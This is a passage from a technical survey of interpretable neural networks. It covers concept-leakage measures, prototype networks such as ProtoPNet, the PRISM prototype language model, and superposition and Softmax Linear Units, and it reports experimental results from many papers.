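Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, look at one concept at a time instead:

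$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

This concepts-task leakage score measures how much more information unit i has about the answer than its true label does, as a share of the total uncertainty. The score is 1, the maximum, in the example of the 3s and 4s. A companion score measures how much more information two units share with each other than their labels do.

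A model can have leakage even when its ordinary accuracy is perfect. Parisini and colleagues trained two soft bottlenecks on synthetic images of coloured shapes, with concept weights λ of 0.1 and 0.01. Both predicted every concept and every answer correctly. When they replaced all the concept scores with the true values, the first model did as well as a classifier trained on true concepts, but the second fell 67 percentage points short. Across eight dataset settings, the correlation between the leakage score and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

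Giving the concept loss more weight reduced leakage, but not to zero. At very high weights, the models learned the task badly or leakage rose again. The minimum leakage was higher when units output unbounded logits than when they output probabilities, since a logit can carry more extra information.

By this measure, bottlenecks that round each concept to 0 or 1 have essentially no leakage. But rounding doesn't ensure that the concepts are meaningful. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts, each of which arbitrarily splits the space of images in two, can together carry a lot of information about an image.

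*CBM-Bench* (2026) now includes the concepts-task score in its standard tests, along with a measure of whether each concept has one clearly best-matching unit. The score covers only the concept units, so it can't detect information that bypasses them. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), an ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052 and a concept embedding model 0.098. An energy-based model, which learns how well images, concepts and answers fit together, had the cleanest score, 0.002, because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

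### Penalising everything but the concept

The usual concept loss requires a unit to contain its concept, but nothing in it discourages the unit from containing other things. Almudévar and colleagues add a term that does. In their "minimal" bottleneck, each unit has a target that depends only on the concept label: +3 if a yes-or-no concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Training adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the unit's output and penalises the distance between the output before noise, f_j(x), and the target t(c_j):

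$$\gamma \sum_j \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f_j(x) - t(c_j)\big)^2.$$

The expression comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, it equals half the squared distance between their centres. Reducing the divergence to zero for every image would remove all information about the image beyond the concept label.

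If a unit outputs 3.5 on every 3 and 2.5 on every 4, the penalty is 0.125γ per image. Because of the noise, a final layer that uses only this unit could classify the two digits correctly just 69% of the time. The fixed targets also make corrections simpler, because "present" now has a definite value and percentiles aren't needed.

To measure what the concept layer encodes besides its concepts, Almudévar and colleagues left some properties unlabelled. These were the floor and wall colours in Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes; the horizontal position in MPI3D, the robot-arm dataset; and the held-back attributes in CIFAR-10 and birds. The table shows what percentage of the uncertainty about these properties the layer removes, beyond what the concept labels reveal.

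| Network | Shapes3D | MPI3D | CIFAR-10 | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 45.5 | 35.0 | 19.8 | 3.8 |
| Ordinary bottleneck | 18.1 | 28.1 | 18.5 | 3.8 |
| Minimal, low γ | 2.5 | 10.7 | 18.0 | 3.4 |
| Minimal, medium γ | 0.2 | 6.7 | 18.1 | 2.8 |
| Minimal, high γ | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.6 | 2.4 |

The ordinary bottleneck removed more than half of the unlabelled information on Shapes3D, but much less on MPI3D and almost none on photographs. Concept embedding models sometimes kept more than the dense network (43.2% on MPI3D and 27.2% on CIFAR-10). Concept supervision alone therefore has no consistent effect on how much other information a network keeps.

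The extra term worked very well on the synthetic scenes. It also removed information that was useless for the task, such as orientation in Shapes3D. The figure for orientation was 42.7% in the dense network, 20.6% in the ordinary bottleneck and zero in the minimal one.

It barely helped on CIFAR-10. Almudévar and colleagues suggest that varied images need a more capable image network. Another likely reason is that the concept units were right only about 85% of the time. A unit's mistakes depend on the picture, so they contain information about the picture.

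The extra term also changed the form of the representation. Ordinary bottlenecks generally matched the concept labels more closely than dense networks did, as measured by CKA, but weren't consistently better at keeping each concept in its own unit. The minimal bottleneck improved on both counts, and the improvement grew as γ increased.

### What a strict bottleneck costs when concepts are missing

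A list of concepts is incomplete if the image contains information about the answer that the concepts don't. In that case, removing leakage has to lower accuracy. These are the accuracies of the same networks, in percent:

| Network | Shapes3D | MPI3D | CIFAR-10 | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 100.0 | 100.0 | 72.1 | 77.4 |
| Ordinary bottleneck | 100.0 | 99.9 | 73.8 | 77.6 |
| Minimal, low γ | 100.0 | 92.7 | 72.4 | 78.3 |
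| Minimal, medium γ | 32.2 | 46.0 | 70.8 | 77.4 |
| Minimal, high γ | 30.1 | 24.9 | 70.5 | 73.5 |

Task accuracy on MPI3D fell from 100% to 24.9%, but bottlenecks that pass on only yes-or-no concepts do no better. These concepts can support an accuracy of roughly 24%, and nearly everything above that came from leakage. The network lost information that the concepts leave out, but it still predicted the concepts themselves almost as well. On birds, concept accuracy went from 96.3% in the ordinary bottleneck to 95.8% at the highest γ.

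On Shapes3D, the minimal network with low γ had lost nearly all information about the floor and wall colours but still identified every shape. The concepts alone allow only about 30% accuracy on that task, so the network's units must still have encoded shape. A leakage test that checks only a few chosen properties can therefore miss the most important one.

The loss on birds is much smaller, at 3.9 points, probably because even a partial list of species-level labels separates most species. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports 73.75% with all 112 concepts and 72.09% with only 16, using a model whose concept part was trained without any signal from the task. Sixteen yes-or-no concepts have 65,536 possible combinations, more than enough for 200 species. The paper calls this separate training a "zero-leakage protocol". That name is too strong, because the parity experiment showed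 that separate training doesn't prevent leakage.

An incomplete set of concepts is more worrying in medicine. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy image, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which these concepts can't express. If the image contains hints of spread, the model may learn to encode them in its score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change what the model encodes about spread.

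### Shuffling the concept labels

Another way to test whether a model's accuracy depends on the meaning of its concepts is to destroy that meaning. Park randomly reassigned the lists of concept labels among the training images, so that a picture of a boat might get the labels of a rose, and then retrained each model from scratch. The lists keep their internal patterns, such as which concepts tend to occur together, but no longer describe the images. If a model can only classify images by using the meaning of its concepts, its accuracy should fall to chance.

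On CIFAR-100, where chance is 1%, the hard bottleneck and Park's latent-class model both scored 1.0%. The stochastic bottleneck scored 5.0%, a small leak. The label-free bottleneck scored 65.3%, about the same as the 64.8% it reached with the real concepts. Label-free models had also stayed accurate with random strings as concepts. Park had to switch off the filter that drops badly matched concepts, because it would have removed all of them. The filter would therefore have caught this failure, which can't be detected from the accuracy figure alone.

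Correcting concepts in models trained on the real labels showed the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, the hard and label-free bottlenecks initially had nearly the same accuracy, at 86.8% and 86.7%. After Park set 50 randomly chosen concepts to their true values, the hard model's accuracy rose to 89.3% and the label-free model's fell to 77.8%.

The shuffling test shows whether a model can work without meaningful concepts, but not whether it uses them when they are available. It also doesn't detect concept scores that rely on the wrong part of the picture. A "wing colour" unit that responds to the bird's head depends on the real link between labels and species, which shuffling breaks.

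### The case for leaving some leakage in

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a strict model will often be too inaccurate to use. The model has to encode the extra information somewhere, and this is a problem only if it interferes with the concepts. In the example of the 3s and 4s, the concept unit could output 1 on both digits while a separate unit encodes parity. Correcting the concept would then leave the parity unchanged.

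Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Let C̄ᵢ be the part of the representation that a correction to concept i changes, and R everything that corrections leave alone. The first condition, sufficiency, is

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C),$$

which means that R contains all the information about the answer that is in the image X but not in the concepts. The second, localisation, is

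$$I(Y; \bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i}),$$

where the subscript −i stands for all the other concepts and Rᵢ is the part of R that belongs to concept i. It means that C̄ᵢ contributes as much about the answer as the true concept does, so the network hasn't stored a second copy of the concept somewhere else.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga uses the loss that made the hybrid bird model respond to corrections, the task loss under full intervention:

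$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\big].$$

With the concepts fixed at their true values, the lowest loss the final layer can reach is H(Y | C, R), which equals H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C). Training can't change H(Y | C), so it can lower this limit only by putting more of the information about Y that C lacks into R. The loss therefore encourages sufficiency, but nothing in it directly enforces localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that localisation arises because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and reading a concept from the unit that already has the right value is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

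The main evidence comes from the hybrid model, which has 500 free units. It was far more accurate than an independent bottleneck with the same 22 concepts (73.3% against 47.6%), yet its five largest weights for each species were on nearly the same concepts. Its concept predictions were almost as good, with an AUC of 93.7% against 93.9%.

A network can learn concept units without a concept loss. Espinosa Zarlenga picked 22 units in such a network and trained it to answer correctly when those units were overwritten with the true concept values. After training, the units' own outputs matched the concepts with an AUC of 80.8%, where chance is 50%.

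### What benign leakage preserves

For the most part, a person can still say correctly what the hybrid's concept units represent. The units' scores are about as accurate as the strict model's, but an accurate score can still contain extra information, as in the case of the 3s and 4s.

Predicting what changing a unit will do is harder. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, a paper that Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, prove that the two conditions don't guarantee that corrections help. For any error rate p below one half, they construct a case in which the concept is wrong with probability p, localisation holds exactly, and sufficiency fails by only

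$$h(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p).$$

If p is 1%, the gap is about 0.08 bits. Yet correcting the concept can increase the squared error by any amount one likes.

Correcting a mistaken concept score can make the model's answer wrong, because the final layer learns what combinations of concept scores and free units mean, including combinations that contain mistakes. Suppose the model regularly misses the black wings of certain ravens, and the final layer has learned that "no black wings" together with a certain pattern in the free units means "raven". With the same pattern, "black wings" might mean "crow". Correcting the wing score would then change the model's answer from "raven", which was right, to "crow".

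People also usually correct only a few concepts, whereas the full-intervention loss trains the model for the case where all of them are correct. Verghese and colleagues found that this loss reduced the harm from correcting every concept but did not reliably prevent harm from correcting only some, especially when the concept list was incomplete. They add a second loss that penalises any step at which correcting one more concept makes the prediction worse. Together, the two losses made harmful corrections much rarer and smaller while maintaining accuracy. Predictable corrections therefore seem achievable even with leakage, but the model has to learn them in training because the architecture doesn't guarantee them.

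Where a model stores leaked information also affects how it responds to concept corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga tested animal classifiers with only 9 of 85 concepts. A joint bottleneck without free units, trained with the full-intervention loss, started out more accurate than the independent model, but its accuracy fell as concepts were corrected. It could store the extra information only in the concept scores, so each correction overwrote some of it.

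With benign leakage, the concepts alone can no longer account for a prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this but replies that strict models can't fully explain their predictions either when the concept list is incomplete. That reply conflates two kinds of explanation. If the deciding feature isn't on a strict model's list of 22 concepts, the model can't explain why a bird is a raven, but it can fully explain why it answered "raven", because the 22 scores determine the answer. A person can trace every mistake to a score or a weight. In the hybrid, the same 22 scores can go with different answers.

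The overlap in the top five weights doesn't settle this either. It shows that the labelled concepts are among the most important single units, but 500 free units with small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The free units also matter a great deal, since the hybrid is right where the independent model is wrong on at least a quarter of the test photographs. That may be an excellent trade for a bird guide, but for the doctor with the biopsy, the free units might contain evidence that the cancer has spread which none of the concepts on the screen would show.

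## Networks that classify by comparison with prototypes

Prototype networks store vectors that stand for parts of training images, and they classify a new image by how closely its parts match these vectors. Unlike a concept layer, they don't need someone to choose a list of names in advance. The explanation for "raven" is a set of paired pictures, such as a wing from the photograph next to a wing from a training image of a raven. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, the best-known design.

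### From patches to a prediction

ProtoPNet starts with an ordinary image network without its final classification layer. For a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, this network outputs a 7-by-7 grid of vectors, one for each patch of the photograph. A prototype is a vector of the same length. The bird model has ten prototypes for each of 200 species, or 2,000 in all.

The model measures the squared distance between a prototype p_j and each of the 49 patch vectors z, and turns the smallest distance into a similarity score:

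$$g_j = \max_{z}\; \log\frac{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+\epsilon}.$$

The tiny constant ε keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. The score is high if at least one patch is very close to the prototype, and near zero if every patch is far away. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.95 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.45 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. These scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

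The last layer is linear, like that of the bird bottleneck, and computes a total for each species as a weighted sum of all 2,000 similarity scores. The weights start at 1 for the species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all others. In another example, the head and wing of a red-bellied woodpecker match two of that species' prototypes with scores of 6.5 and 4.4, adding 10.9 to its total.

### How training places the prototypes

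Chen and colleagues first train the image network and the prototypes together, with the last layer fixed. They minimise the usual classification loss plus λ₁Clst + λ₂Sep, where

$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{p_j \in P_{y_i}}\;\min_{z}\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2, \qquad \text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{p_j \notin P_{y_i}}\;\min_{z}\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2.$$

Here P with the subscript yᵢ is the set of prototypes for the correct species of image i, and z runs over the image's patches. The clustering term falls when every image has some patch close to a prototype of its own species. The separation term falls when each image's patches lie far from the prototypes of other species.

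Separation discourages prototypes for properties that several species share. A raven prototype for a plain black wing would also lie close to the wings of crows, so the loss pushes it away from them. Chen and colleagues intend this, since they want prototypes characteristic of one species. But training then moves two wings apart in the network's space because of their labels, even if they look the same to a person. A concept bottleneck tends to do the opposite, because ravens and crows share its "black wings" unit.

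Next comes projection. Chen and colleagues replace each prototype with the nearest patch vector from any training image of the same species:

$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z \in Z_j}\lVert z-p_j\rVert,$$

where Z_j contains all those patch vectors. Each prototype is now the exact representation of a real patch, which the program can show to a user. Chen and colleagues prove that projection doesn't change a correct prediction if the prototypes move only a little and the top species is far enough ahead. With ten prototypes per species, the required lead is at least 2 × 10 × log 2, or about 14 points, so the proof covers only confident predictions.

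Finally, they refit the last layer with a penalty that shrinks the negative weights towards zero. The network then relies less on elimination, such as classifying a bird as a raven because it doesn't resemble a crow.

*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of prototype-based models, gives the usual reasons for calling ProtoPNet interpretable: the last layer is linear, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The architecture guarantees the first two, but whether the prototypes mean something to a person depends on what the network learns.

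### Accuracy against the same networks without prototypes

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNets with the same image networks trained without a prototype layer, using photographs cropped to the bird. The table shows the percentage of test images classified correctly.

| Image network | With prototypes | Without prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1 | 74.6 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0 | 75.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 |
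| ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 81.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 | 82.2 |

The prototype layer raised the accuracy of the two VGG networks and lowered that of the others by up to 3.5 points. On a dataset of 196 car models, the loss was at most 3 points. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy on birds to 84.8%, but ordinary networks usually improve when combined too.

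### Close in the network, alike to the eye

The paired pictures explain a prediction only if patches that are close in the network's space look alike to a person, and patches that look alike are close in that space. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues tested both conditions in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021).

They first took a photograph in which, say, a head prototype matched the bird's head, and searched for a slight change to the pixels that would move the match elsewhere, such as to the stomach. They let each pixel value change by at most 8 on a scale of 255, too little for a person to notice. An attempt succeeded if it moved any of the five best-matching prototypes. On 200 correctly classified photographs, they succeeded with 99.5% for a ProtoPNet based on ResNet-18 and 93.0% for one based on ResNet-34.

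For the other direction, they compressed all the photographs of 100 randomly chosen species as low-quality JPEG files and trained new ProtoPNets. The ResNet-34 model classified 82.1% of test images correctly when they had the same compression pattern, but only 46.1% when they were uncompressed. Similarity scores also fell sharply without the compression, although the two versions of a picture look almost the same. The model had learned to use compression as a clue to the species, which a user can't discover by seeing one wing next to another.

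Dense networks are also vulnerable to adversarial noise and compression, so the prototype layer didn't create these weaknesses, but it didn't make them visible either. The compression result is more worrying in practice because nobody has to attack the model. Medical images from different hospitals could differ in a similar way. The failure resembles leakage in concept layers, where a score also contains more information than its label suggests.

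Hoffmann and colleagues tried a remedy for each problem. Training on adversarial noise cut the success rate of their first test to 34% and 27%, but accuracy fell by about 20 points. Randomly compressing half of the training images, regardless of species, reduced accuracy much less. The ResNet-34 model then scored 77.7% on the original images and 76.6% on the test set in which only the 100 chosen species were compressed. Its similarity scores also became more stable, but not completely stable.

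Even a sound match between two wings doesn't show whether they matched because of colour, shape or texture. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a separate explanation for each learned prototype. In effect, this applies a post-hoc interpretability method to a model designed not to need one.

### Whether the highlighted patch drives the score

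ProtoPNet draws a box around the part of the photograph that matches a prototype. But the image network mixes information from neighbouring regions, so the vector for one patch also depends on pixels outside it. Sacha, Jura and colleagues measured the effect of these outside pixels in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023). For each bird photograph, they took the best-matching prototype, left everything inside its box unchanged, and altered the pixels outside to lower the similarity score as far as possible.

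The score depended on more than the highlighted patch. It fell by 23.7% on average, and an average of 13.5 prototypes from other species moved ahead of the original one. The old and new boxes overlapped in 76% of their combined area. Accuracy dropped from 76.4% to 68.2%.

To repair the model, Sacha and colleagues then ran each training image through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the box hidden, and penalised any difference between the two similarity maps. They also covered random rectangles in the training images. After this, the same attack lowered the score by only 1.7%, and accuracy on ordinary photographs was 76.5%, no worse than before. The repair worked about as well on cars but barely helped ProtoPool, a variant that shares prototypes between species. So training can make the location of the evidence much more reliable with little or no loss of accuracy.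 It doesn't ensure that the patch and the prototype look alike to people, because a network can match two patches by a texture that people don't notice.

### What people get from the explanations

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports the first user studies of ProtoPNet and of ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. The 50 participants in each study judged bird classifications without seeing the species names.

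In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With ProtoPNet, they believed 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the wrong ones. In a harder task, they saw four possible predictions for the same photograph, each with an explanation, and had to pick the correct one, so guessing would score 25%. On photographs that the models classified correctly, participants scored 54.5% with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. They scored 71.2% with Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method that marks the image regions behind an ordinary network's prediction. When the model was wrong, Grad-CAM users did no better than chance, and Kim and colleagues reported no matching figure for the prototype models.

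The comparison may be somewhat unfair to ProtoPNet, because Kim and colleagues showed mainly the matched patches. ProtoPNet's full explanation is very complex, and they left out most of the technical details after pilot studies.

They also asked participants to rate how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, these ratings had almost no correlation with the model's scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, they used a rank correlation and interpreted negative values as agreement. The correlations were −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other, and neither was statistically significant. But the reported p-values imply only about ten data points per correlation, too few to rule out moderate agreement. The evidence for a gap is therefore much stronger for ProtoTree than for ProtoPNet.

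### Repairs, and how well they align with people

Later designs try to bring the network's measure of similarity closer to people's. PIP-Net makes two altered copies of each training image and trains the network to assign corresponding patches to the same prototype. Other designs use human feedback or let people design the prototypes, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025). *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) splits up prototypes that match several distinct kinds of patch.

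Baniecki and Biecek (2025) showed in *Birds look like cars* that, even in newer prototype networks, neither high accuracy nor a high similarity score is evidence that a prototype looks like the image it is matched to. They took ProtoViT, a recent prototype model built on a transformer, and replaced its stored bird patches with the closest patches they could find in photographs of cars. The model still identified bird species with 85% accuracy. They also planted a hidden trigger in a PIP-Net that classifies skin lesions. The trigger changed the diagnosis from benign to malignant, and the displayed prototypes could conceal the reason. Both manipulations require full access to the model, so they don't show what ordinary training produces.

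For models trained in the ordinary way, recent results are mixed. *Tell me why* (2025), which builds prototypes on a large pretrained vision model, checked 50 random images for each prototype. One prototype responded to a bird's breast in all of them, and another to people in 82%. A third responded to text in the image, such as a photographer's signature, which is a useful warning about the dataset. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) checked whether, for points that people had labelled "wing" or "bumper", any of the ten closest prototypes had a description naming that part. At least one did for 66% of points on birds, 70% on other animals and 84% on cars. Accepting a match from any of ten prototypes makes the test lenient, but it also rejects accurate descriptions, such as "solid orange feather", that don't name the part.

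*DisParQ* (2026) reports a study in which 120 people rated how consistently a prototype's patches showed the same part, and tried to find the matching region in a new image. On cars, participants rated *DisParQ*'s prototypes as significantly more consistent than a competing method's. On PartImageNet, a more varied dataset, they rated all three methods similarly low.

*Engram Memory Network* (2026) tests likeness more directly, though with computed measures instead of human judges. Its model's matched images were about 17% closer than those of ProtoPFormer, the best earlier model in the comparison. In another test, the models were trained on CIFAR-100 with only the labels of broad groups, such as "large carnivores". An image and its best-matching prototype belonged to the same hidden class in 39.9% of cases for the new model and 19.5% for ProtoPFormer. Each group contains five classes, so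 a model that found the right group and then picked at random would score 20%, which means ProtoPFormer's prototypes showed no sign of likeness beyond the labels it was trained on. The new model's prototypes clearly did, although most of its matches were still wrong.

These tests cover consistency, part names and computed likeness. They don't show whether a model's similarity scores rise and fall with human ratings, which Kim and colleagues examined. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) argues that prototypes learned without concept labels may simply capture recurring visual patterns. Its method ties prototypes to named concepts and shows a picture of each, so it needs a list of concept names, which ProtoPNet didn't need.

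### A language model built on prototypes

*Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to text with a model called PRISM, mainly to trace a model's output to the training text behind it. Three of the paper's four authors have ties to Guide Labs.

PRISM leaves the transformer unchanged up to its last layer, where each token has a vector z. A dense model multiplies z by a matrix W to get the logits. PRISM first compares z with K stored prototypes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. It sets negative similarities to zero and keeps only the k largest. With aᵢ for these similarities and r for the part of z that the prototypes miss, the logits are

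$$\ell = Wz = Wr + \sum_{i} a_i\,(W p_i), \qquad r = z - \sum_i a_i p_i.$$

Each prototype has a fixed score for every token in the vocabulary, given by Wpᵢ, so it always gives the same words the highest scores. The mixture is non-negative because no aᵢ can fall below zero, but a prototype can still lower the score of particular words.

The remainder r makes up for whatever the prototypes miss, so the sum always equals Wz, exactly as in a dense model. The prototypes therefore put no hard limit on what PRISM can compute. Any effect on learning has to come from three terms that Ley and colleagues add to the loss. One penalises the squared length of r. The other two are

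$$R_1 = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i}\max_t a_{t,i}, \qquad R_2 = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\max_i a_{t,i},$$

where t runs over the T tokens in a batch. R₁ pulls each prototype towards its nearest token vector, and R₂ pulls each token vector towards its nearest prototype.

A PRISM prototype is the centre of a cluster, and users inspect it by looking at the training passages nearby. Ley and colleagues did not include a projection step, which would equate each prototype with one example and its one observed continuation, because the vector for a token stands for a whole range of possible next words.

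On simple children's stories, the clustering terms raised the loss of a 124-million-parameter model only from 1.244 to 1.251, but they raised the average similarity between a prototype and its nearest token from 0.18 to 0.99. Before the word "cake" in one story, the top prototype favoured "tiger", "gorilla" and "child" without clustering, and "cake", "pastry" and "batter" with it. Here the constraint selected a more readable model from many that predict about equally well.

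This model depended mostly on its prototypes. Removing them raised the loss by 8.1, while removing the remainder raised it by 0.64. Even the smaller increase nearly doubles the perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss.

Training also changed the form of the representation. Ley and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the final vectors of several models, then replaced the vectors with the autoencoders' reconstructions. This raised the loss by 0.47 in a dense model, 0.26 in PRISM, and 0.33 in a version of PRISM without the clustering terms. The penalty on r therefore accounted for much of PRISM's smaller increase. When they added prototypes to a finished dense model and trained it further, the average similarity between prototypes and tokens reached only 0.47.

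### Scale, loss and what the prototypes represent

Ley and colleagues trained PRISM and matching dense models on 10 billion tokens each, from two collections of web text.

| Training text | Parameters | Dense perplexity | PRISM perplexity | Extra loss per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 124 million | 21.45 | 23.56 | 0.09 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 350 million | 17.83 | 20.22 | 0.13 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 760 million | 16.18 | 18.38 | 0.13 |
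| FineWeb-Edu | 1.6 billion | 15.24 | 15.96 | 0.05 |
| Nemotron-CC | 1.6 billion | 15.50 | 17.90 | 0.14 |

The run in the fourth row also used twice as many prototypes and kept 32 active instead of 256, so its small gap doesn't show that scale removes the disadvantage. On Nemotron-CC, PRISM needed 40 to 50 billion tokens to match the perplexity the dense model reached at 10 billion. PRISM's average accuracy on seven standard language tests ranged from level with the dense model to 2.4 points below it.

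The largest model's 16,384 prototypes mostly represent ways in which a text can continue. One responds after "San" and favours "Francisco", "Diego" and "Antonio". Others complete web addresses, amounts of money or the phrase "For more information, please". Some are closer to topics, such as bodies of water or medical imaging. A prototype for years responds to a passage on when America entered the Second World War, but ranks 1945 above the correct year, 1941. Its scores are fixed, so it ranks the years in that order in every context. It can explain why the model predicts a year, but the preference for the right year has to come from other prototypes or the remainder.

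The prototypes' names are less reliable than these word lists. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the names from each prototype's favoured words and nearby passages. It called one prototype "psychological concepts", although the examples suggest a narrower group, the words that follow "a sense of", such as "purpose" and "belonging". Ley and colleagues also chose their published examples partly because the words and passages agreed, so it is unclear how many of the 16,384 prototypes are as easy to read.

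Intervening on the prototypes does change the model's behaviour. Ley and colleagues found 86 prototypes whose favoured words matched a list of sexual terms, and suppressed them while the model generated 50,000 texts. Another language model rated the texts' sexual content on a scale from 0 to 2, and the average rating fell from 0.67 to 0.15 with no loss in text quality. However, Ley and colleagues subtracted each prototype's contribution five times, when subtracting it once would have removed it. This steered the model away from those words, which is a stronger intervention than removing the prototypes.

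## Sparse activations, codebooks and experts

PRISM lets only a few prototypes contribute to each prediction, but the layers before them are as dense as in any other transformer. Other researchers impose activation sparsity within a network's layers, so that only a few units, or a few blocks of units, are active on any one token. They supply neither concept names nor stored examples. They hope that a network limited to a few active parts per input will use each part for one thing, although the incentive for superposition works against this.

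### Why networks let features share units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this incentive in networks small enough to check by hand. Each input is a list x of n features. A feature is absent, with value zero, with probability S, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct it:

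$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss is the squared error, summed over the features and weighted by each feature's importance.

The smallest interesting case has two features and one hidden unit. With W = [1, 0], the unit stores only the first feature. With W = [1, −1], it stores both, since h = x₁ − x₂ and the two outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). The outputs are correct when only one feature is present. If only the first is present, with value 0.8, they are 0.8 and 0, and if only the second is present, with value 0.5, they are 0 and 0.5. But if both are present with those values, h is 0.3, the outputs are 0.3 and 0, and each is wrong by 0.5.

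How much this matters depends on how rare the features are. Suppose they are equally important and each is present with probability p. Sharing the unit causes errors only when both are present, and the expected loss is p²/3. Storing one feature and always guessing the average value of the other gives an expected loss of p/3 − p²/4, so sharing is better when p is below 4/7. If each feature occurs in one input out of a hundred, sharing cuts the loss by 99%.

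The trained networks behaved much like this. When features were common, the networks stored the most important ones separately and dropped the rest. As features became rarer, the networks stored more of them, and each feature switched quite abruptly from being absent to sharing space with others. Networks without the ReLU never shared space between features, because they could not filter out the interference. Many features of text are rare. A language model may store information about a minor public figure whose name occurs less than once in a million tokens, so training could very strongly favor sharing.

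Sharing also creates connections between unrelated features. With W = [1, −1], for example, the first feature has a weight of −1 into the output for the second. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, regard such interference weights as a central obstacle to explaining a model's circuits in general, rather than its behaviour on one example.

In another experiment, networks with 40 hidden units computed the absolute values of 100 features. Many units had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. Nearly all of such a unit's strongest activations come from its main feature, while its weak activations come from a mixture of features. Someone who looks only at the strongest activations would conclude that the unit responds to only one feature.

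Elhage and colleagues removed superposition from their toy networks by penalizing the total activation of the hidden units. The loss went up because the penalty in effect discards features below a certain level of importance, so the constraint changed which information the networks kept.

### The Softmax Linear Unit

A few months earlier, much the same team had tried to reduce superposition in full-size language models. A transformer alternates between attention, which moves information between tokens, and feedforward layers, which process each token separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the function that the feedforward units apply to their inputs:

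$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x), \qquad \text{softmax}(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

The softmax gives each unit a share between 0 and 1, and the units with the largest inputs get nearly all of the total. Each unit's output is its input multiplied by its share. The network can still spread a feature over many units, but the feature then comes out much weaker. A feature that puts 4 into one unit and 0 into three others comes out as about 3.8 in that unit. A feature of the same overall size that puts 2 into each of four units comes out as 0.5 in each, a quarter of its original size.

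Models that used SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and the drop was greater in larger models. The team removed this drop by following the SoLU with a LayerNorm, which rescales a list of activations to a standard size. In models from 10 million to 50 billion parameters, the loss was then usually within 0.01 of the baseline's, with total losses between 1.6 and 3. SoLU models did somewhat better at arithmetic and somewhat worse at trivia, with no consistent difference elsewhere.

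To measure legibility, several authors examined 60 randomly chosen units from each model without knowing which model they came from. They spent a minute or two on each unit, reading about 20 passages that activated it strongly. A unit passed if one rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models of 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of baseline units and about 60% of SoLU units passed. At 64 layers, the figures were 33% and 42%, a difference of about five units, which could easily be chance. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the baseline and the SoLU model.

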